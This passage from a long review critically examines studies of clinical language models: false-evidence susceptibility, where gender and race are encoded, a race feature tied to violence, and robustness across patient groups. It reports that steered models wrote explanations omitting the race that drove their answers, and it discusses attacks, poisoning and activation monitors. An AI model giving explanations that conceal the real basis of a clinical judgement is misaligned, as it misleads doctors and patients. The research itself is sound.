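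The nine models often answered "uncertain" to such questions without the reports, but with them they mostly gave the answer that would have been correct for the original drug. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, replacing the treatment raised each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points. When the replacement was a toxic substance, up to 80% of the written reasoning showed no sign that anything was wrong.

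The questions partly encourage this behaviour because they are about the outcome "given these studies". A reader who answers that the studies report a benefit is correct, though ideally the reader would also comment on the mustard gas. Mo and colleagues accept that it is unclear when to follow the evidence and when to reject it.

They also examined how one model, Qwen2.5-7B, internally represented an absurd treatment. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to distinguish everyday objects from real treatments when each term appears alone, then applied it to every mention of "toaster" in the altered trial reports. The probe classified the toaster as an object at first, but after about six mentions it consistently classified it as a treatment. This complete shift did not occur when the researchers scattered the word through unrelated medical sentences.

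Mo and colleagues interpret this as the model briefly activating its knowledge of toasters before the false evidence overwrites it. The result covers only one harmless word in one model. For toxic substances, they examined only answers, written reasoning and answer probabilities, so they did not show that a model internally recognises a poison and then stops recognising it.

"Overwrites" may be too strong even for the toaster. If a report says patients receive a toaster twice a day, a model that reads it correctly should represent "toaster" as a treatment in that report, but it may still retain the information that a toaster browns bread. The control sentences don't show whether it does, because "toaster" replaced random nouns in them and so had no consistent role as a treatment. One could test this by training a second probe to detect household appliances and checking whether its signal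 also disappears. Steering the representation back toward "object" would then show whether the shift affects the answer.

Readings of a model's internal activations can still be useful for monitoring. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) translated activations into plain language and found that the translations revealed deliberate manipulation more often than the model's answers did in all eight conditions, although in one condition neither was sensitive enough to be useful.

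### Where models encode gender and race

Researchers have used the same tools to study how models represent a patient's identity. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) starts with OLMo-7B, which described 98% of its invented sarcoidosis patients and 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients as female. The actual US figures are about 64% and 76%.

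Their method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. They ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model, saved the activations for "Male" at one layer, and inserted them at the name of the disease while the model wrote a vignette. To compare layers, they calculated

rewrite score = (probability of "Male" after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

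The score is 0 if the insertion leaves the probability of "Male" unchanged and 1 if it raises that probability to 1. A rise from 0.1 to 0.55, for example, gives a score of 0.5. The score peaked at layer 18, in the part that processes each token separately.

The copied activations did not reliably change the patient's gender at their natural strength, but at double strength they made every patient male, and the text remained as fluent as before. This result does not show whether the model uses the same activations in ordinary operation. A second test is more convincing because it needed no amplification. When Ahsan and colleagues copied activations from the word "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, into vignettes about colon cancer, the share of female patients rose from 8% to 96%. So the model's activations for a disease name carry gender information even when the text doesn't mention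 the patient's gender.

Information about race was less concentrated than information about gender, with effects in both an early layer and several middle layers. Changing one layer had a weaker effect than it did for gender, but changing several neighbouring layers together worked better. The published version by Ahsan and colleagues extends the gender result to three open models. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) also found information about race and ethnicity spread across many features in three models, though the emphasis on geography, language, culture or history varied by model.

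Ahsan and colleagues then tested whether the encoded identity affected clinical judgements. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the gendered words and inserted an identity by changing the model's activations. OLMo judged patients to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when the inserted identity was female rather than male, and 8.25 points more often when it was Black rather than white. These figures are averages over four wordings of the question, with spreads of 2.2 and 5.8 points, so the second in particular depends a lot on the wording.

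In a second test, the model listed possible diagnoses for one case per comparison, 500 times for each patient identity. The average rank of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.24 places between men and women and by 0.08 between Black and white patients. Both differences were statistically significant, but repeating one case 500 times doesn't show whether they would appear in other cases, and a shift of 0.08 places would seldom matter to a doctor.

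### A feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace connected the representation of race with a harmful prediction. They trained a classifier to infer whether a patient was Black or white from the autoencoder features of their discharge summary. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The most predictive feature alone ranked a random Black patient above a random white one 63% of the time in the smaller Gemma 2 model and 72% in the larger, compared with 50% for guessing.

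The feature was active on "African American" and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and altercations with the police.

Ahsan and Wallace next amplified the feature while asking the models, for each of 500 hospital summaries, whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Amplifying features for white patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and +9 in the larger.

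The size of the increase partly reflects how the researchers chose the steering strength. Using a separate set of summaries, they chose the strength that gave the most "yes" answers relative to a measure of how unnatural the text was. Because this method favors a large effect, the 51 and 80 points do not estimate how much more often the model calls a real Black patient belligerent.

A more basic problem is that the feature responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police as well as to race, so amplifying it may suggest violence directly. Ahsan and Wallace therefore overstate their case when they describe the experiment as changing only the patient's race. But the overlap is itself troubling, because it means the model uses some of the same internal representation for "Black" and for "incarceration".

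None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason for the answer, even though the prompt made the models state the patient's race first and, after steering, most of them wrote that the patient was Black. In one example, the smaller model justified its new "yes" by citing stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. A doctor who checked that explanation for racial bias would have found no sign of it. The explanations in MedFuzz also often omitted the details that had changed the answer. However, the researchers imposed the patient's race through the activations, and a model might explain its answer differently when the note states the patient's race.

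### Removing the feature, or asking the model to ignore race

If a feature carries a harmful association, setting it to zero might remove the bias. This worked reasonably well when the models invented patients with a given condition. The table from Ahsan and Wallace shows what share of those patients were Black.

| Condition | Before | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature removed |
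|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

It worked much less well on more realistic tasks, such as judging from a hospital summary whether a patient was at risk of one of these conditions or deciding whether to give pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace removed seven features related to race from one model and nine from the other. In three of the five tests, this had no effect on the difference between Black and white patients, and in the other two it reduced it only slightly. Removing the features at five layers at once did not help.

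An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the difference in four of the five tests. In the fifth, about cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made the model lean toward "yes" for white patients. The instruction therefore worked better than intervening inside the model in the realistic tasks, which makes it more regrettable that the MedGemma experiment did not include it.

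Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is entangled with clinical concepts in longer notes. If so, removing every trace of race would also remove medical information, and researchers would have to decide whether each clinical feature is a proxy for race. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) examines whether bias can be removed from general-purpose models without erasing demographic information, and finds that the mechanisms vary with the context and the model. A set of features that works for one task may therefore need to be replaced for another.

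### ClinicalBERT's word predictions

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, examined ClinicalBERT, the encoder that Vijayaraj used for synthetic notes. The audit measures the model's probabilities for a masked word rather than its hidden states, so it shows the effects of the model's internal associations but not their location. Disclosure is not applicable because ClinicalBERT doesn't write explanations.

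Soetan took 98 sentences from MIMIC-III notes, inserted eight combinations of race and gender, and compared the probabilities the model gave to words such as "agitated", "refused" and "agreed" with those it gave for a white man. For Black patients of both genders, the model gave lower probabilities to "requested", "agreed" and "declined". It made "agitated" less likely for Black patients and more likely for Hispanic and Asian men, so it did not consistently describe minority patients more harshly.

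Soetan's main conclusion is that the model mostly generates this bias itself rather than inheriting it from the notes it was trained on. In 21 of 32 significant results (66%), the model's difference ran in the opposite direction from the difference in those notes. For instance, "refused" appeared about twice as often in Black patients' notes as in white patients' notes, but the model made the word less likely for Black women.

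The audit's term for this, "bias amplification", is confusing because amplifying a difference would mean making it larger in the same direction. The evidence is also thin. If the model's direction were unrelated to the direction in the notes, about 16 of the 32 results would disagree by chance, and 21 or more would disagree about 6% of the time. Some of the word counts must also be small, since "agitated" never appeared in the notes of Asian patients. The audit reports 32 significant results in one place, but in another it reports that all 17 survived a correction for multiple tests.

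The safer conclusion is that ClinicalBERT's predictions depend on race and gender in otherwise identical sentences. If someone used ClinicalBERT as an external encoder to compare how far an edit moves the embeddings of Black and white patients' notes, a gap could come from ClinicalBERT rather than from the model that makes the diagnosis.

### Do hints and identity use the same directions?

None of these studies tested whether the directions that an attack exploits overlap with the directions that encode race or gender. None of them measured a targeted change to the input, the resulting shift inside the model and a difference between patient groups in the same experiment. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz measured the input change and the resulting shift but did not divide the patients into groups. Ahsan and Wallace compared groups, but they imposed the shift inside the model themselves.

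The published directions cannot simply be compared, because they come from MedGemma, OLMo and Gemma 2, and the numbers in one model's hidden state have no counterpart in another's. Within a single model, the comparison would be easy. If Δ is the shift caused by the hint and r is the direction that encodes race at the same layer, their overlap is

cosine(Δ, r) = (Δ · r) / (length of Δ × length of r)

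The cosine between two directions is 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. MedGemma-27B's hidden states contain 5,376 numbers, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero. A cosine of 0.2 would therefore be far larger than expected by chance, although both directions might share only something general, such as a response to any sentence about people.

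Overlap between the two shifts would not by itself show that an attack works better on one group, and an attack can work better on one group without it. In the two-number example, take a note at (2, 3) with a score of 11, and suppose that naming a different group lowers b by 0.9, which reduces the score to 10.1. A hint then lowers a by 0.1, which takes 0.4 off either score. The score for the original group falls to 10.6 and the answer stays "urgent", while the score for the other group falls to 9.7 and the answer flips. The hint succeeds for only one group even though the two shifts are perpendicular and their cosine is exactly 0. Whether the answer flips depends on how far each shift moves the case toward the decision boundary, as in the drawing by Nanda and colleagues.

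A direct test would therefore run the same cases with different patient identities, with and without the hint, and record both the answers and the shift toward the boundary. MedGemma's weights are public and exam questions usually state the patient's sex, so splitting the 1,273 existing results by sex would be an easy first step. But with roughly 640 questions for each sex and about one in ten answers flipping, a robustness gap of less than about five percentage points could easily go undetected.

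## Corrupted hospital notes compared by race, age and sex

Koo (2026), in *Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes*, compared robustness across patient groups directly by corrupting the real hospital notes of 8,000 MIMIC-IV patients in the same way and checking whose predictions got worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, both small and old by late-2026 standards, read the discharge summaries from each patient's recent hospital visits and predicted the diagnoses at the next visit.

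Koo sorted the diagnoses into 46 broad categories, such as "Heart Diseases", and patients had nine on average. The main measure, recall@10, is the share of a patient's actual diagnoses that appear among the model's ten predictions. Precision@10 is the share of those predictions that are correct.

### Four kinds of random damage

Each note received one of four kinds of damage:

- removal of 20 to 30% of the laboratory values
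- duplication of earlier notes, at a rate of 30 to 40%, to imitate careless copying and pasting
- sound-alike substitutions, such as "pane" for "pain", at a rate of 5 to 15%
- scanning errors, such as "h1story" for "history", also at 5 to 15%

The damage to the notes was random, so the results concern ordinary accidents rather than adversarial changes. The correct answers are the diagnoses already on record from the next visit, so damaging an earlier note cannot change them. This is a clear advantage over masking symptoms, as Vijayaraj did.

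The damage barely affected average performance. Gemini's recall was 0.4787 with the original notes and 0.4781 when some laboratory values were missing. It rose slightly under the other three kinds of damage, to at most 0.4808. GPT-4o-mini's recall was 0.3629 with the original notes and between 0.3608 and 0.3636 with the damaged ones. For patients with nine diagnoses, a change of 0.002 is about one correct prediction for every 50 patients.

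Hospital records are repetitive, which probably explains much of this. A patient with heart failure may have the diagnosis written out many times, so a few scanning errors don't hide it. Chronic illnesses also tend to reappear at the next visit. But a model that ignored the notes and always listed the ten most common categories would also be perfectly robust, and Koo doesn't report how well such a list would do. The averages can also hide changes that cancel out, and the paper doesn't report how often individual predictions changed.

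### Smaller groups have wider intervals

Koo argues that the stable averages hide larger fluctuations and wider uncertainty intervals in the results for minority patients. Koo states that these differences persist after controlling for group size, but doesn't describe how this was done. The published numbers allow a rough check.

The intervals come from bootstrapping. A program repeatedly draws patients at random from a group, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average recall each time. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. Koo divides its width by the group's average to get a relative width, which should be about

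relative width ≈ 3.92 × (standard deviation of recall between patients / average recall) / √(number of patients)

If patients in two groups vary equally around their averages, a group one quarter as large should have an interval twice as wide. The table shows Gemini's results. Each predicted width is the White group's width, 0.0205, adjusted only for the number of patients.

| Group | Patients | Recall, original notes | Relative width | Width predicted from size | Largest change in recall after damage |
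|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5,742 | 0.470 | 0.021 | – | +0.003 |
| Black | 1,153 | 0.504 | 0.044 | 0.046 | −0.005 |
| Hispanic/Latino | 381 | 0.517 | 0.085 | 0.080 | +0.007 |
| Other | 263 | 0.482 | 0.101 | 0.096 | +0.010 |
| Asian | 240 | 0.509 | 0.100 | 0.100 | +0.011 |
| Unknown | 221 | 0.476 | 0.111 | 0.104 | +0.008 |

Group size alone predicts every interval's width to within about 7%. The remaining differences hardly need explaining, since the Hispanic group's width varied between 0.079 and 0.085 across the five versions of the notes. For GPT-4o-mini, the predictions are within about 8%. Koo also cites false positive rates as evidence of instability, but for Gemini on the original notes, every minority group's interval is narrower than its size predicts.

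These intervals show how much the average would vary with a different sample of patients, not how sensitive the model is to damage. A model that gave the same answers for damaged and undamaged notes would still have a wide interval for the 240 Asian patients. All the widths in the table come from the original notes, and damage did not consistently increase them. For Asian patients, GPT-4o-mini's interval narrowed under all four kinds of damage.

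In the last column, recall did change more in the smaller groups, which looks more promising for Koo's argument. But chance changes are also larger in smaller groups, in inverse proportion to the square root of group size. Multiplying each group's largest change by √(number of patients) adjusts for this. White patients then have the highest figure for Gemini (0.23, against 0.11 to 0.18 for the others), and Black patients have the highest for GPT-4o-mini. A real effect shared by all White patients would not shrink with group size, so the 0.23 may partly reflect a small real improvement. Most of the largest changes were also gains in recall, which are hard to describe as fragility. The 0.011 for Asian patients, for example, is an increase after sound-alike errors.

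Gemini's recall fell for Black patients under all four kinds of damage, by up to 0.0046, and rose for White patients under all four. This is the closest the data come to showing a robustness gap, but the four comparisons are not fully independent because they all use the same answers to the original notes. If those answers were unusually good for Black patients by chance, all four kinds of damage would look harmful. GPT-4o-mini does not show this pattern, as its recall for Black patients fell under two kinds of damage and rose under the other two.

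### Why the youngest patients vary more

Age is different, because group size does not fully explain the widths. The 4,488 patients aged 61 and over had a relative width of 0.021 for Gemini's recall. From this, size alone predicts 0.043 for the 1,108 patients aged 18 to 40, but the reported figure is 0.052, about 23% wider. For GPT-4o-mini the excess is 39%. (The paper's chart for age prints GPT-4o-mini's results for both models, so these Gemini figures come from its appendix.)

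Younger patients probably have fewer diagnoses, which makes recall vary more from patient to patient. One extra correct prediction raises recall by 0.25 for a patient with four diagnoses, but by only 0.11 for a patient with nine. Assuming ten predictions per patient, Gemini's recall and precision imply about 5.5 actual diagnoses in the youngest group and 9 in the oldest. If the model had an independent 50% chance of finding each diagnosis, recall would have a standard deviation of about 0.21 in the youngest group and 0.16 in the oldest. The published intervals imply standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.17, so the number of diagnoses could account for much of the difference between the groups. Variation in that number among younger patients would add to the difference.

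For precision, the excess comes almost entirely from Koo's dividing the interval widths by the average. Gemini's precision averaged 0.30 for the youngest patients and 0.43 for the oldest, so the same width is relatively larger for the youngest. The standard deviations implied by the intervals are nearly equal, at 0.17 and 0.18.

Younger patients may also be harder to predict because they come to hospital for different reasons. In Koo's sample, mood disorders and injuries were common among them, while older patients mostly had heart disease and high blood pressure. Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, found that this kind of difference mattered more than group size. They trained three models to assign diagnostic codes to MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. The best model, Clinical Longformer, found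 71% of the codes for patients aged 90 and over, who made up 3% of the data, but only 37% for patients aged 18 to 29, who made up 7%.

Jones and colleagues then compared each group's average pattern of diagnoses with that of the whole dataset. The less typical the pattern, the worse the model did, with a correlation of −0.97 for one combined measure of precision and recall. The correlation with group size was 0.37 and not statistically significant. The groups overlap, and the 18-to-29 group is an extreme outlier that could produce much of the −0.97 correlation by itself, so that figure is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The notes were undamaged, so the experiment helps explain why predictions for young adults are worse but doesn't show whether damage affects them more.

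Koo blames an imbalance in the models' training data, but presents no evidence about what either model was trained on. Again, the youngest group's interval was already wide before any damage. It widened slightly for Gemini, from 0.052 to at most 0.055, and narrowed for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.068 to between 0.064 and 0.066. Under all four kinds of damage, GPT-4o-mini's average recall rose for the youngest patients and fell for the oldest. Gemini mostly showed the reverse.

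The sample contains almost equal numbers of women and men, and their intervals are almost equally wide. Koo concludes that the models are resilient across the sexes, but the similar widths are weak evidence for this because equal group sizes would produce them anyway. Scanning errors raised Gemini's recall by 0.0043 for women and left it unchanged for men. That gap is nearly as large as the biggest one between Black and White patients (0.0048), yet the paper describes the results by sex as remarkably consistent and those by race as systematically fragile.

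### Cancer predictions for young adults

The most worrying results are for individual diagnoses. For patients aged 18 to 40, GPT-4o-mini's score for blood and endocrine cancers fell from 0.36 to 0.21 when laboratory values were missing. It fell to 0.20 with scanning errors, 0.23 with sound-alike words and 0.31 with duplicated notes.

The score is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises how well a model identifies patients with a diagnosis. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guesses at random scores about the proportion of patients who have the diagnosis.

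Koo doesn't report how many of the 1,108 young adults had such a cancer, and the number may be very small. Suppose it was 15, and the model predicted cancer for 12 patients, 8 of them correctly. If the software computes the AUPRC from these yes-or-no predictions, it is 0.36. It would drop to 0.21 if two of the correct predictions had gone to patients without such a cancer. With 30 cancers and 24 predictions, four correct predictions would have to move to cause the same drop.

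Losing blood counts could make leukaemia harder to predict, but scanning errors, which need not affect those counts, reduced the score just as much. All four falls also start from the same score of 0.36, which may have been a lucky result. The score for "cancers of other systems" fell under three kinds of damage but rose from 0.13 to 0.18 under scanning errors, which looks more like noise than a consistent effect.

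Another row in the same table shows a problem with the categories. The score for "Postpartum and Puerperal Complications" stayed at 0.033 or 0.034 however the notes were changed. That equals 37 of 1,108 patients, as expected if the model almost never predicted the category. The paper's list of categories places osteoarthritis and other joint diseases under this heading. A model is right not to predict a complication of childbirth for a man with knee osteoarthritis, but Koo's scoring counts this as a miss. The list also places broken arms and legs under "Neonatal Trauma and Injury", so mislabeling may also explain some of the poor performance on injuries.

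### A prompting method with a small effect

Koo proposes a method, NECHO v3, to make the predictions more accurate and robust. It combines the 46 categories, demographic information in the prompt, and instructions to reason in stages. The model first summarises how the patient's health has changed, then chooses broad systems such as "Diseases of the Circulatory System", and finally picks categories within them.

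Koo removed one part at a time and tested GPT-4o-mini on original notes and notes with scanning errors.

| Version | Recall, original notes | Recall, scanning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Without staged reasoning | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Without demographic information | 0.343 | 0.347 |
| Without the 46 categories | 0.109 | 0.096 |

Staged reasoning adds about 0.005 to recall and barely changes the loss from scanning errors, which is 0.0006 with it and 0.0009 without it. Demographic information adds 0.015 to 0.020 to recall, although recall without demographic information rises when the notes contain errors. The 46 categories have by far the largest effect, but they also make the task much easier, because ten guesses cover a larger share of 46 broad categories than of the 295 narrower ones that Koo started from.

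The paper calls scanning errors the most damaging corruption, but they improved Gemini's overall recall. The paper's claim that the method makes results fairer is also doubtful. Each figure labelled "fairness" is one group's true positive rate, and the comparison doesn't show whether the gap between groups narrowed.

### How to test for a robustness gap

Koo already has each patient's results with and without damage, which is most of what a proper test needs. For each patient, let

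D = recall with the damaged notes − recall with the original notes

The robustness gap is the average D in one group minus the average D in the other. Its standard error is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of D in the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients. Pairing removes the differences between easy and hard patients, which account for most of the width of Koo's intervals.

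The conclusion depends on s, which can't be calculated from the published averages. When laboratory values were missing from Gemini's input, the gap between Black and White patients was 0.0048. If each patient had nine diagnoses and half the patients gained or lost one correct prediction, s would be about 0.08 and the standard error 0.0025, so the gap would fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level. If only one patient in five was affected, the standard error would be 0.0016, a third of the gap, which is normally considered good evidence. Even then, this gap would be the largest of many. Two models, four kinds of damage and eight comparisons between groups (five for race, two for age and one for sex) give 64 tests, of which about three should look significant by chance.

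Resampling White patients in groups the same size as the Asian group would test the claim about wider intervals. The software would repeatedly draw 240 White patients at random and calculate the interval for their recall. If the typical relative width is about 0.10, as the formula predicts, the Asian group's interval is no wider than expected for a group of its size.

An interaction test puts the comparison into a single model:

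recall = patient's usual level + a × damage + b × (damage × group)

Here "damage" is 0 for the original notes and 1 for the damaged ones, and "group" is 0 or 1. The coefficient a is the effect of damage in the first group, and b is the extra effect in the second, which is the robustness gap. With two versions per patient and nothing else in the model, b equals the difference between the two groups' average values of D. Unlike a comparison of averages, the model can also include damage × age and damage × number of diagnoses. Without these terms, a difference in age could explain an apparent gap by race, since Jones and colleagues report a median age of 63 for White patients in MIMIC-IV and about 51 for Hispanic patients.

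The models should also answer the original notes several times, to show how large a gap run-to-run variation produces by itself. Testing several random versions of each kind of damage would likewise show how much the gap varies by chance. Gaps involving the smallest groups would still be hard to detect. If s is 0.08, a comparison of 240 Asian patients with all the White patients would often miss a gap smaller than about 0.015, and every change in the table by race is smaller than that.

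Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, used much of this design on 61,782 emergency visits at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Their model, which helps decide how urgently patients need care, was a set of random forests (combinations of many decision trees), not a language model. They also added information instead of removing it, replacing each patient's list of conditions known on arrival with the fuller list from the end of the visit. They resampled the data 50 times, ran the model with both lists for the same patients, and compared the change between Black and White patients.

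The fuller lists helped the model rank patients by their risk of admission about equally in both groups. The ranking score, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking, rose by 0.057 for Black patients and 0.058 for White patients. But false alarms about admission rose by 2.8 percentage points for Black patients and 5.2 for White patients, and the interval for the difference (1.8 to 3.1 points) excluded zero. Whether a gap appears can therefore depend on the measure, so researchers need to choose one before seeing the results.

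The groups also received different amounts of new information. The share of visits with an empty list fell from 36% in both groups to 20% for White patients and 24% for Black patients. This difference in the records can produce a gap even if the model responds identically to each added condition. (Some conditions may also have developed after arrival, although leaving out sepsis and acute kidney injury did not change the result.) Koo's deletions could have the same effect, since removing a quarter of the laboratory values takes more from a patient who had more tests. The notes also differ in content. In *Write It Like You See It* (2022), a classifier given one nursing note from a Black patient and one from a White patient in MIMIC correctly identified which was which about 83% of the time.

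### Attack success by patient group

No published study appears to report how often attacks on clinical text succeed for different patient groups. Yang and colleagues' preprint, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024), reports attack success on MIMIC-III notes by model and task. *MedAttacker* (2021), which attacks risk models by replacing diagnostic codes in patients' records, averages the success rate on each dataset across those models.

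*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) reports vulnerability by age and sex, but for chest X-ray models with poisoned training data. On one measure of missed diagnoses, patients under 20 had a vulnerability score of 3.85 in the main test set, compared with 0.94 for patients aged 40 to 60. The ranking of age groups changed in data from other hospitals, where the scores for patients under 20 were slightly negative.

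The closest result on real hospital records concerns privacy. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, studied attacks meant to reveal whether a patient's data was used to train a model. One of their datasets was MIMIC-IV-ED, which covers emergency visits at the same Boston hospital. They trained 200 models to predict hospital admission from 64 clinical features and identified the 1% of records most exposed to the attack. Records from Black patients were 31% more common in this group than in the whole dataset, and records from patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more common.

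Knolle and colleagues attribute the differences at least partly to group size, because a model tends to memorise unusual records. Here, size affects the model itself, whereas in Koo's intervals its effect is statistical. They leave open whether the same groups are more exposed to other attacks. There is no strong reason to assume so, because a privacy attack exploits what a model remembers about its training data, while an altered note exploits how close a new case lies to a decision boundary.

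A fair comparison of attacks on notes across patient groups would count only patients the model diagnosed correctly from the unedited note, and would allow the same number of attack attempts per patient. It would also account for note length, since a longer note has more places to edit. If attacks succeeded for 40% of one group and 50% of another, about 390 such patients from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

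## Patients' writing style, gender cues and language

Hospital staff wrote the notes that Koo damaged. When patients write to a medical model themselves, their messages vary in tone, spelling and language, and some of these differences are related to gender, education or country of birth. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features change a model's advice when the medical facts stay the same.

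### Nine edits and three treatment questions

The messages came from OncQA and r/AskaDocs. OncQA contains GPT-4's summaries of invented cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and r/AskaDocs contains health questions that people posted on Reddit. Gourabathina and colleagues excluded conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian and prostate cancer, which left 61 cases from OncQA and 147 from Reddit. They then edited each message in the nine ways listed in the table below.

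Four models answered every version three times at a temperature of 0.7: GPT-4, Llama 3 in two sizes, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. All are several generations old. The smaller Llama then read the free-text answers and extracted a yes or no to three questions:

- MANAGE: should the patient manage the problem at home?
- VISIT: should the patient see a clinician?
- RESOURCE: does the patient need a test, a referral or another medical resource?

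The smaller Llama, which evaluated the answers, had also written four of the nine edits and was one of the models tested. The researchers checked its evaluations by hand, but the choice of evaluating model can affect the results. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) varies both the answering and the evaluating model in simulated mental health cases.

To allow for run-to-run variation, Gourabathina and colleagues counted the answers that changed after an edit and subtracted the number that changed when the models answered the original message again. They did the same for changes toward less care, such as from "see a doctor" to "manage at home".

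### Advice that changed in both directions

The table shows the results for MANAGE, in percentage points above run-to-run variation. The last column is the difference between the other two. It gives the changes toward more care if both published rates are shares of all answers, as their definitions suggest.

| Edit | All changes | Toward less care | Toward more care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful wording ("oh god", "really") | 12.9 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
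| Uncertain wording ("I think", "maybe") | 9.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Typing errors in 3% of characters | 7.0 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Exclamation marks for full stops | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Extra spaces or line breaks | 6.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Gourabathina and colleagues emphasise the shift toward self-care. They report average increases of 7.3 points in changed answers, 4.6 points in changes toward self-care, and 4.1 points in self-care advice that was wrong when judged against doctors' answers. But the nine rows average 3.8 points toward less care and 3.9 toward more, so the net shift could be close to zero. Typing errors and uncertain wording mostly pushed the models toward more care.

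The evidence for reduced care is stronger on VISIT. Compared with simple repetition, the average edit increased changed answers by 2.8 points and changes toward less care by 3.8 points, so changes toward more care must have become slightly rarer. Overall accuracy on the patient messages did not change, as one would expect if the edits replaced some errors with others.

A further test applied seven of the edits to 1,333 exam and dermatology cases. Diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 points on average, whether the model read the full case, questioned a simulated patient or read a summary of the conversation. The drop was 7.5 points with the full cases and 7.6 in the longer conversations, although the researchers describe the problem as worse in conversation.

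The results of a check at temperature 0 are hard to interpret because the paper's text and table disagree. The text gives a baseline of 0%, since identical messages should get identical answers at that setting, and reports that edits changed 24% of recommendations. The table gives 24% as the baseline. If the table is right, colourful wording added only 1.5 points on MANAGE and swapping the gender added 8.5, whereas colourful wording had the larger effect at the higher temperature.

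### Women, men and the model's guess

On VISIT, the models' advice to women changed more often than their advice to men under most edits. Advice to women also shifted toward less care more often, including in cases where doctors had recommended a visit. On MANAGE, advice to men varied more, even without edits, but the models wrongly told a larger share of women to manage at home.

The most quoted result is that extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. In the published example of this edit, however, a 51-year-old woman's message contains the stray word "male" twice, once in the middle of "developed". If the mistake is only in the table, it doesn't affect the result. If the test messages also contained the stray word, the edit conflicted with the women's recorded gender and matched the men's, and the gap may have little to do with spaces. The example of gender removal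 has a similar error, because the edited record lists the female patient's gender as male.

The gap is also based on few patients. Doctors' answers were available for 80% of the OncQA cases and 60% of the Reddit ones, or about 137 in all. If half were women, a 7-point gap amounts to about five patients. Running four models three times each doesn't increase the number of patients. The women and men in the sample also had different illnesses.

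Gourabathina and colleagues also removed the gender markers, asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and compared the patients it guessed were women with those it guessed were men. They found similar gaps and concluded that a model's perception of gender is key to understanding its biases. But the best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time, so comparing these groups provides little evidence about real women and men.

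In OncQA, GPT-4 did not recommend urgent action for any patient it assumed was a woman. This assumption may have led it to give less urgent advice. Alternatively, it may have guessed that patients were women because their problems were mild, and given advice that suited those problems. Comparing equally urgent cases would help to separate these explanations.

### Style as a demographic cue

Writing style can carry information about a group that nobody has named, because some features are more common in one group than another. By Bayes' rule,

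odds that the writer is a woman = odds before × (rate of the feature among women / rate among men)

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, cite research in which women used tag questions, such as "isn't it?", about twice as often as men. If a writer is equally likely to be a woman or a man, one tag question therefore raises the probability that the writer is a woman to about 67%. Language models learn by predicting text, and information about the writer helps predict what comes next, so training rewards them for picking up such patterns.

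Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two versions, one with wording more common among women and one with wording more common among men. The four models they tested tended to give plainer and less formal replies to the women's wording. Adding a man's or a woman's name had no consistent effect. In a small Llama model, names and wording left traces in nearly the same places, which suggests a link, but the models could also be responding to the hedges in the wording without representing gender.

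According to *Safer for Whom?* (2026), earlier work found that African American English elicits negative stereotypes from models even when the text doesn't mention race. The measured bias can change in size and even direction when researchers signal the same identity by a name or an explicit label rather than by dialect, so a result for one cue doesn't carry over to the others.

### Which patients the edits stand for

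Gourabathina and colleagues meant each edit to represent a group of patients:

- gender swapping: women
- gender removal: non-binary patients
- uncertain wording: people with health anxiety
- colourful wording: people with a dramatic disposition
- typing errors and extra spaces: people with limited English or little experience with technology

Earlier research also associates both uncertain and colourful wording with female authors.

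These changes only roughly represent the patient groups they stand for. The typing errors are random letters, as in "somekthing", whereas someone with limited English is more likely to choose the wrong tense or word, which can change the meaning. A record with the pronouns removed doesn't necessarily describe a non-binary patient. Uncertain wording may also change the medical facts. "I think I've developed a rash" leaves some doubt about whether there is a rash, and a doctor might reasonably ask for a photograph before advising treatment.

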